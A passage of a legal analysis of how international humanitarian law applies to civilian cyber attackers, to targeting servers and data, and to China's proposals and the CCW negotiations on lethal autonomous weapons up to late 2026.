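If the volunteers are civilians, the enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and has the purpose of supporting one side against the other. The Tallinn experts adopted the same three tests, and Huang and Ying adjust them.

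Huang and Ying require an objective likelihood of harm. They criticise the second Tallinn Manual for accepting an "intended or actual effect", because intention alone would then be enough. Their version protects civilians better, since under the Manual's wording a hacker with a hopeless plan could become a lawful target.

They illustrate the test with two attacks, imagining that civilians had carried them out in wartime. Stuxnet would qualify because it damaged centrifuges, but the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites and networks would not, since they caused inconvenience but no injury or destruction. The contrast is slightly misleading, because physical damage is only one way to meet the test. Harm to military operations also counts, and under the ICRC's guidance electronic interference with military networks can be enough. Disrupting the army's fuel deliveries would therefore qualify even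 if no servers were damaged. Taking a pension office's website offline would not, and volunteers who did only that would keep their protection from attack, although the police could still arrest them.

The ICRC's guidance requires the act to cause the harm in "one causal step". Huang and Ying find this too strict, because a cyber attacker's aim is often a knock-on effect. They would ask whether the damage is the normal and natural result of the act and whether the person could foresee it. A contractor who maintains an army's email system would remain protected, while one hired to carry out attacks would not. But their test makes more civilians lawful targets than the ICRC's does, which is odd given that they want to limit militarisation.

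To apply the test, they borrow the "cyber kill chain", a model of intrusions from the arms company Lockheed Martin. It divides an attack into seven steps:

1. reconnaissance
2. weaponisation, which packages the malware
3. delivery
4. exploitation of a weakness
5. installation
6. command and control
7. action on the objective.

Huang and Ying think it is hard to establish a direct link to the harm during the first four steps, because the attacker may not know what will happen next. From installation onwards, he can probably foresee the damage.

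The model is useful for describing an attack but is a poor basis for deciding who is responsible for it. Lockheed Martin designed it to help defenders interrupt intrusions. Some malware runs by itself after delivery, the third step, so that may be the last human act. The person who plugs in the USB stick may know exactly what it will destroy. Early steps can also count as direct participation in hostilities under the ICRC's guidance, because sending tactical targeting information for an attack qualifies.

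The volunteer who runs the code is the easiest case. He harms a military operation directly and on purpose, so he loses his protection from attack while he does it.

Huang and Ying would protect a programmer from attack if she writes general-purpose malware, even if she sends it to the army she supports. They would not protect her if she built it for a specific hostile act, because her work would then be an integral part of the operation. France took a similar view in 2019, when it listed developing software specifically for a hostile act as an example of direct participation in hostilities. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a supplier participates directly if she knows that others will use her malware for attacks but doesn't know the target. The ICRC's guidance probably protects programmers more, since it treats assembling a bomb in a workshop as too remote from the explosion to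 count as direct participation.

Huang and Ying ask whether a person who orders an attack takes a direct part in hostilities, but they don't answer. In its 2006 decision on targeted killings, which they cite on other points, Israel's Supreme Court said that those who send an attacker, decide on an attack or plan it also take a direct part. Huang and Ying's own causation test gives the same result, because an organiser who picks the fuel servers and tells the operator to start can foresee what will follow. Someone who merely urges the public to "fight online" is too far removed from any particular attack.

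It is also hard to decide how long a civilian who carries out cyber attacks may be targeted. An attack may last a few minutes, and the same person may repeat it every evening for a month. The ICRC treats each act separately, so he regains his protection each time he stops. The Tallinn experts split between this view and counting the whole period from the first attack to the last. Huang and Ying admit that separate counting makes little operational sense for repeated attacks, but reject the continuous count because it would treat a civilian like a soldier. They make an exception for members of organised armed groups, who remain targets for as long as they have a combat role. The enemy will rarely find any other attacker in time, so a lawful response will usually have to be technical or come later through the courts.

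The number of such people may grow. Huang said at an AALCO and ICRC panel in New Delhi in May 2026 that AI had greatly reduced the expertise civilians need to take part in cyber operations, according to ICRC's *Civilians in cyber operations* (2026).

### Servers and shared networks

Whether the fuel servers are a lawful target does not depend on the volunteers' status. The test for a military objective has two parts, an effective contribution to military action and a definite military advantage from attacking it. Huang and Ying insist on checking each part separately, and disagree with commentators who think that an object that meets the first will generally meet the second.

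The second part matters more online than for a bridge or an ammunition depot. If one route through a network fails, data can take another. Attacking servers that contribute to military action may bring no advantage if a backup takes over within seconds. Huang and Ying also cite the uncertainty about how far Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme. That is less relevant, because the legal test depends on the advantage the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and investigators may struggle to measure the results of any attack.

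They also reject the American view that an object can qualify as a military objective by indirectly sustaining the enemy's ability to fight. Banks and online shops pay taxes that buy weapons, so this view would leave very little of a modern economy's network protected from attack. Most of the Tallinn experts also rejected it.

Shared networks are the hardest problem for the principle of distinction. Huang and Ying cite an estimate that about 98% of American government communications travel over civilian networks, though they caution that not all of this traffic is military. The Tallinn experts treated any object with both military and civilian uses as a military objective. They compared a computer network to a road network. If an army is likely enough to use some of the roads, its enemy may attack them without knowing which ones the army will choose. Wang Meili and Chen Yu ask what cyber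 infrastructure anywhere would then be safe.

Huang and Ying give a better answer than either by applying the ordinary two-part test to each shared object, so a cable does not become a target merely because some army emails pass through it. They doubt that the whole internet could ever qualify, and attacking it would in any case cause civilian harm far out of proportion to the military gain. Proportionality also protects civilians who depend on a target that does qualify. If the fuel servers also run a city's water supply, the volunteers' side must weigh the loss of water against the military gain from delaying the fuel.

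In doubtful cases, Protocol I presumes that a normally civilian object is not in military use. Under the second Tallinn Manual, a "careful assessment" is enough, which gives a commander more room. The ICRC has urged states to keep military and civilian systems apart where they can. Separating them is becoming harder as armies buy services from private technology companies. Huang said in New Delhi that this trend raises difficult questions for the rules on targeting.

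### Is data an object?

The volunteers might delete the data on the servers but leave the servers running. Few lawyers would object if they deleted the army's fuel schedules. Whether they may lawfully delete the country's pension records depends on whether data is an "object", because the Protocol's protection of civilian property covers only objects.

Most of the Tallinn experts said that data is not an object, because it is intangible and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol described an object as something visible and tangible. A minority would have protected certain data. On the majority's view, deleting pension records would break no rule on civilian objects unless it also damaged equipment or stopped it from working. The experts did protect medical data, under the special rules for hospitals.

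The ICRC has since argued that this leaves too large a gap. It says civilians should not lose protection because governments have replaced paper files with digital ones. Huang and Ying agree, at least for essential civilian data. They argue that the meaning of "object" can evolve and that lawyers should read the word in light of the treaty's purpose, which is to protect civilians.

Huang and Ying acknowledge that the Chinese text of the Protocol, which is as authoritative as the English one, is evidence against their view. It uses *wuti* (物体), which Chinese dictionaries define as a thing made of matter that occupies space. The French text uses *bien*, which can include intangible property. When texts differ like this, the law of treaties prefers the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. That rule helps Huang and Ying, although they don't use it.

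Zhu Yanxin, of China's National Defence University, proposed instead that data can be a military objective without being an object, because the Protocol limits attacks to military objectives and defines these "in so far as objects are concerned". The wording allows this, but Huang and Ying point out that the two-part test applies only to objects, so there would be no standard for deciding which data an army may attack.

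A rule protecting all data could also forbid operations that do little harm, including some of the psychological operations in which armies already alter or delete online material. Limiting protection to essential data avoids most of this problem, but someone then has to decide which data is essential. Pension and tax records are strong candidates, while a ministry's old press releases are not.

Governments disagree as well. France applies the principle of distinction to content data, such as civilian bank records, and Costa Rica also treats civilian data as protected. Israel said in 2020 that only tangible things can be objects. Huang and Ying found that Chinese scholars had paid little attention to the question, and they could report no official Chinese position.

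In 2021 they thought it was probably too early for a treaty on cyber warfare. They wanted states to clarify the existing rules first and, where interpretation was not enough, to add new ones before a disaster happened. According to the ICRC, Huang made a similar argument in New Delhi, calling for clarity on distinction and proportionality and for a look at whether new rules are needed. Civilian data would be a sensible place to start, though Israel and France would have to agree on the same rule.

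## Autonomous weapons and military AI

Huang has no known publication or talk on autonomous weapons, and his remarks on AI in New Delhi concerned civilians who join cyber operations. His government has been reluctant to discuss how IHL works in cyberspace, but it has made a fairly specific proposal about autonomous weapons.

### China's 2022 proposal

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group in Geneva, China asks states to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". A reconnaissance drone that flies itself would fall outside the talks, because its autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to attacking it.

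China would divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. The ban would cover weapons that combine five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution. China suggests the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model.

Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but humans would have to keep control of them and be able to suspend them at any time. Their use would also have to comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, the duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians. China calls for "tiered and categorized regulation" of these weapons without defining the tiers. It recommends training for the people who build and use them and suggests that states write ethical norms first. Each country would choose its own measures, so this part of the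 plan comes close to self-regulation.

### A munition that its operator can recall

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an operator launches one above a road. Its software searches for armoured vehicles, and the drone dives at the first one it recognises unless the operator calls it back.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's paper | Does the munition have it? |
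|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough lethal payload | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | No, the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
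| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software stays the same |

The munition has one of the five characteristics, so the ban would not apply. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can intervene or stop the munition, and it then has three. The ban would still not apply, even if the munition's software is poor enough to mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

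The jammed munition doesn't fit China's acceptable category either, because nobody can suspend it. China does not explain what states should do about weapons that fall between the two categories. The gap matters because armies want autonomy partly to keep weapons working when communications fail. China lists reducing dependence on humans and outside resources as a main purpose of autonomy.

The condition that a weapon kill indiscriminately narrows the ban further. IHL already forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a military objective, so any weapon that met all five conditions would almost certainly be illegal today.

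### Arguments about the narrow ban

China defends its approach mainly on grounds of national defence. A weapon can perform some steps of an attack by itself without killing indiscriminately, so China argues that general restrictions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even limit peaceful uses of the technology. It also warns that broader discussions will produce more disagreement and make any result harder to reach.

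The first argument is a good reason not to ban self-steering reconnaissance drones. It does not explain why states should ban weapons that choose and attack their own targets only if those weapons are also unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn.

The argument about reaching agreement is better. The blinding-laser protocol is narrow too. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for aiming and measuring distance. A narrow rule that the major powers obey may protect more people than a broad one they reject. But several armies were developing blinding lasers when states banned them, whereas it is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that it could not stop, aim or predict. Armies that accepted a ban on such weapons would be giving up very little.

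In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues that the proposal's five-part test leaves out many weapons that China is developing, and that some of these could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality. He also thinks partial autonomy makes it harder to decide who is responsible for an unlawful attack. For example, if one operator supervises thirty munitions and has a few seconds to stop each, a government could say that a human was in control, although the operator had no real chance to notice a mistake.

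Mako says weapons outside the ban would need only "appropriate" human involvement. This understates China's conditions for acceptable weapons, which include the power to suspend them at any time. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires China to review the legality of new weapons. Like other major powers, China reveals little about how it does this, so outsiders cannot check whether a Chinese weapon meets China's own conditions.

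### Proposals for a wider treaty

In 2023, fourteen states, including Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, proposed a CCW protocol that would ban autonomous weapons incapable of complying with IHL and require strict human oversight of the rest. The CCW's members could not agree to go that far. In September 2025, 39 states called for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, including a ban on weapons that lack human control suited to the context.

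Like China, these states want to ban some weapons and regulate others, but they consider one serious defect enough for a ban. The jammed munition might well be illegal under their rules, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to go further. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His proposal would ban a recallable munition that targeted soldiers, even if it worked perfectly.

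Some Chinese scholars also want more than national self-regulation. In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, they argued that existing IHL does not fully address the problems of AI weapons. They wanted new IHL rules, national laws with "transparency mechanisms", and legal advisers for designers and programmers. They thought countries with advanced AI, which would now include China, should set the example.

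Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023), in a Chinese-language report for Tsinghua University, described the dispute over human control as mainly between developed countries led by the United States and a coalition of thirteen developing countries. That division has since become less clear. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on the expert group's work. Its 44 sponsors included France, Germany and Sweden as well as Angola, Pakistan and Peru, but not China.

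### Votes and talks in 2025 and 2026

China supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). In October 2025, Chinese delegates told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that states should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on which ones to regulate. On 6 November, the committee adopted a resolution urging the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument. The resolution received 156 votes in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained.

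Later that month China (2025) submitted a working paper to the CCW. China called the convention the most appropriate forum, supported further talks and asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. The paper did not mention the five characteristics or a new treaty on autonomous weapons. This does not necessarily mean that China had changed its policy, because the paper covered the whole convention and much of it was about landmines. Mako found that China had kept the five-part test throughout that year's expert meetings.

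Support for the General Assembly's work grew slightly in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The CCW's expert group had by then finished its own work, adopting a report by consensus on 4 September after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text defines the weapons, affirms that IHL applies, requires human judgement and control, and covers accountability and ways to reduce risk, but leaves open whether any future instrument would be binding.

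Governments reacted the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, but still wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. The agreed definition removed at least part of the obstacle that China had named a year earlier.

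The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

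States will now "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The accord may not be legally binding, and any state can still block it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, blames the United States as well as Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately stalled. Both accounts can be true, since the United States could bargain over the wording and still oppose a binding treaty.

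Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian* article also lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This is weak evidence, because the same list includes European and NATO states in general, yet the summary later names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Russia also blocked the negotiations, so China never had to show how wide a ban it would accept.

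### Comparison with China's cyber diplomacy

China wants new treaties on both cyberspace and autonomous weapons, but on weapons it wants states to agree on the basic concepts first. It asks for new legal instruments on cyberspace even though states still disagree about basic concepts such as sovereignty. National interest probably explains much of the difference. Chinese delegates present cyberspace as a field where developing countries have fallen behind, so new rules there would mainly restrain other states, while a broad weapons treaty would restrain China's own army.

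China is also less cautious about IHL when it discusses autonomous weapons than when it discusses cyber operations. Its diplomats warned that IHL could legitimise cyber war. By the same reasoning, rules on how a machine may lawfully kill could legitimise autonomous weapons, but China doesn't make that argument. It uses distinction and proportionality to define the weapons it considers acceptable.

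There is a reasonable case for treating autonomous weapons and cyber operations differently. An armed drone is built for war, while computer networks mostly serve civilians, so discussing the law of war for drones does not turn a civilian space into a battlefield. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) warned that cyberspace was becoming militarised but offered only broad principles for military AI, such as prudence and putting people first.

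AI makes it harder to separate autonomous weapons from cyber operations. Yang (2025) considers autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyber operations together in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, a note for a commission that the Dutch government launched. Malware that chose which hospital or power station to disable would raise many of the same questions as an armed drone. China's 2022 proposal would probably not cover such malware, because it is not a weapons platform with a lethal payload.

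### Applying Huang's reasoning to weapons

Huang's work on cyber operations suggests how he might approach autonomous weapons, though the following is inference and not a view he has expressed. He prefers written treaties and fears that powerful states will create customary law through their own practice. The armies that first use autonomous weapons could likewise establish how much human control is enough. That would be a reason to negotiate a treaty soon, but this time China would be one of the powerful states whose practice shapes the law.

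Huang and Ying insist on checking both parts of the test for a military objective, which matters for autonomous weapons too. Software may recognise an army fuel truck but have no information that the unit waiting for the fuel surrendered an hour ago, so that destroying the truck would bring no advantage. If their approach applies to autonomous weapons, a person with up-to-date information should judge the advantage, or the commander should limit the time and area of the attack so that the judgement made at launch still holds. A recall button would not be enough if the operator lacked the information to decide when to press it.
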